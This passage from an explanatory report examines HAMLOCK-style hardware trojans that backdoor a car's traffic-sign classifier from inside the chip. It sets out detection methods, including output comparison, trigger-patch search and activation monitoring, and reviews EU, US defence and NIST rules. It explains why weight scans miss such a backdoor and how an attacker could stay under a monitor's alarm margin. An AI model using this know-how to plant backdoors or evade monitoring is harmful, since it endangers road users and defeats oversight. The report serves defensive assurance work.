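The carmaker might not even need the trigger, because it trained the classifier and can run its own copy in software to compare the answers with the chip's. On traffic signs, HAMLOCK lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points, which means different answers on at least 10 to 100 of the carmaker's 10,000 test photographs. HAMLOCK's models use 32-bit numbers, and at that precision rounding differences between two correct chips should almost never change an answer, so even ten mismatches would need an explanation.

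This test is much weaker if the manufacturer rounds the weights to 8 bits, because rounding also changes some answers. It doesn't work if the carmaker downloaded a model that somebody had already altered, because the carmaker's own copy would contain the same changes. In that case, the carmaker has to find inputs that activate the trojan.

It could look for them in the weights. For each unit, it would search for a small patch that produces an unusually high activation, add the patch to ordinary photographs, and compare the chip's outputs with the software's. VGG-16 has 4,224 channels (groups of units that detect the same pattern) in its convolutional layers. Testing one patch per channel on 100 photographs would take 422,400 images, or about three and a half minutes at 2,000 images a second, plus the time to find the patches. This should work best against the one-unit version. If the trojan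 depends on three units in different layers, a patch that activates one may not activate the others.

Nobody has reported trying either test on HAMLOCK. Both would also miss a trojan that activates only at a certain mileage, unless the test ran long enough.

Bhunia suggests monitoring in use, which could catch such a trojan when it acts. The carmaker could record the highest activation of each channel over its 10,000 clean photographs and have the car raise an alarm whenever a new image exceeds one of these records. But each clean image has about a one-in-10,000 chance of breaking any given record, so with 4,224 channels, a clean image would break about 0.4 records on average. To avoid frequent false alarms, the alarm would need a margin above each record, and the attacker could try to stay within it. The monitor should also run on a different chip, because a manufacturer that can alter logits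 can alter the activations the monitor receives.

### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

The carmaker will have scan results, signatures, test reports and photographs from different teams. An assurance case organises such evidence into a logical argument for a single claim, for instance that nobody has tampered with the car's ability to recognise stop signs. Dstl distinguishes evidence about how people built a product, such as records of who had access to the weights, from evidence about the product itself, such as a comparison of the chip's outputs with the software's. A case usually contains both.

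The claim about stop signs depends on several smaller ones:

- Nobody poisoned the training photographs.
- The weights contain no backdoor.
- The car runs exactly those weights.
- The chip calculates what the weights specify, including on images with a trigger.

A model team could support the claim about backdoors, and a hash could support the claim that the car runs the right file. That evidence would not rule out HAMLOCK, because the weights contain no working backdoor and the file is the one the team scanned. Writing the case down makes it easier to notice that nobody has supplied evidence about how the chip behaves on triggered images.

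Multiplying the miss rates of separate checks gives their combined miss rate only if their misses are unrelated. In that case, a model scan that misses 12% of attacks and a chip inspection that misses 30% would together miss 3.6%. But an attacker who knows both checks will look for an attack that passes both, so the combined miss rate could be higher.

Dstl also advises looking for negative evidence by trying to make the system fail. If a team finds none, it probably hasn't looked hard enough. The amount of evidence needed depends on the likelihood and consequences of a failure, and on how many systems are in use and for how long. A classifier in half a million cars needs more evidence than the same classifier in ten test vehicles. A system is often trained on one chip and deployed on another, so Dstl recommends running most or all of the tests on the deployment chip.

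### Bills of materials

An assurance case needs to identify which parts its evidence covers. A software bill of materials lists a product's packages and their versions. CycloneDX, a common format for these lists, added machine-learning models in 2023, and a rival format, SPDX, added models and datasets in 2024. For a model, the list can include the base model, the training data, the developer and the hash of the weights. In 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a framework for hardware bills of materials that covers components and where they come from.

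Such lists help most when someone discovers a problem. If researchers find a backdoor in a public base model, the carmaker can look up which of its classifiers use that model. If a chip supplier turns out to be dishonest, the carmaker can find the affected cars.

A bill of materials wouldn't list HAMLOCK's circuits, because the saboteur wouldn't declare them. But if the carmaker combined the bills for its model and its chip, it would see whether the same company had handled both. It could then have a second company convert the model, or choose the chip before telling the chipmaker which model the chip would run. HAMLOCK would then require two companies to cooperate, or one person with access to both.

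### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets security requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems need measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning and model flaws. They must also be as resilient as possible to internal faults, and developers may use backups for this. Running answers on a second chip would count as such a backup.

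Article 15 doesn't mention chips. A recital, which explains the law but doesn't create duties, says that attackers can exploit "the underlying ICT infrastructure", which developers should take into account as appropriate (artificialintelligenceact.eu). That phrase could include the processor, but the recital doesn't specify what anyone should check. Research on robustness has a similar gap. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) attributes unwanted changes in a model's outputs to the model, its input or its training data.

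These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in road traffic management. For AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. A developer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling more units without meeting the requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

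Article 15 won't apply directly to the carmaker's cars, because the Act leaves motor vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval laws. When the Commission writes new rules under those laws, it has to take the Act's requirements into account.

The postponement was partly due to missing technical standards, which would tell developers how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management, has appeared. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

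### What US defence rules and NIST cover

The US defence authorisation act of December 18, 2025 contains two relevant sections. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the Pentagon had 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to adopt a policy on AI security. The policy must address model tampering, supply chain attacks and model files that run malicious code, among other threats. The section doesn't mention hardware.

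AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) goes further by requiring a security framework that covers counterfeit parts, data poisoning and tampering. The Pentagon must then change its procurement rules to make AI contractors follow the framework. The law sets a deadline for a progress report, but not for the framework or the new rules. Its definition of the technology covers "all associated components", but the examples it lists are code, weights, methods, data and test software, not chips.

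The framework is supposed to build on CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors, which is changing. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* reports that the Pentagon halted the programme's next phase, and Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, describes a review under way in September.

Older rules cover some of the hardware. Since 2014, many defence contractors have had to run systems for detecting counterfeit electronic parts. A Pentagon instruction first issued in 2012 directed important programmes to buy custom military chips from accredited suppliers, which would make an attack like HAMLOCK harder. Congress may add reporting duties. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October proposal for large AI contractors, and a Senate bill on GovInfo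 explicitly includes compromises of the hardware supply chain.

NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies unless a contract or another rule makes it binding. SP 800-218A (2024) covers the development of AI models, SP 800-193 (2018) covers firmware, and SP 800-161 (revised in 2022) covers supply chains.

| Layer | EU AI Act, Article 15 | US defence act, sections 1512 and 1513 | NIST guidance |
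|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Measures against poisoning, where appropriate | Framework must cover poisoning | Check data before training (SP 800-218A) |
| Weights | Measures against model poisoning and flaws, where appropriate | Policy must cover model tampering | Protect weights and record their origin (SP 800-218A) |
| Model files | Not named | Policy must cover files that run code | Verify integrity (SP 800-218A) |
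| Chips | Not named | Framework must cover counterfeit parts | Manage suppliers and counterfeits (SP 800-161) |
| Firmware | Not named | Not named | Protect, detect changes and recover (SP 800-193) |
| Results in use | Resilience to faults | Policy must set standards for testing and monitoring | Monitor models in use (SP 800-218A) |

Neither Article 15 nor the two US sections mentions hardware trojans or requires anyone to compare a model's answers on the final chip with its answers in software. A carmaker that wanted this test from its chip supplier would have to write it into the contract.
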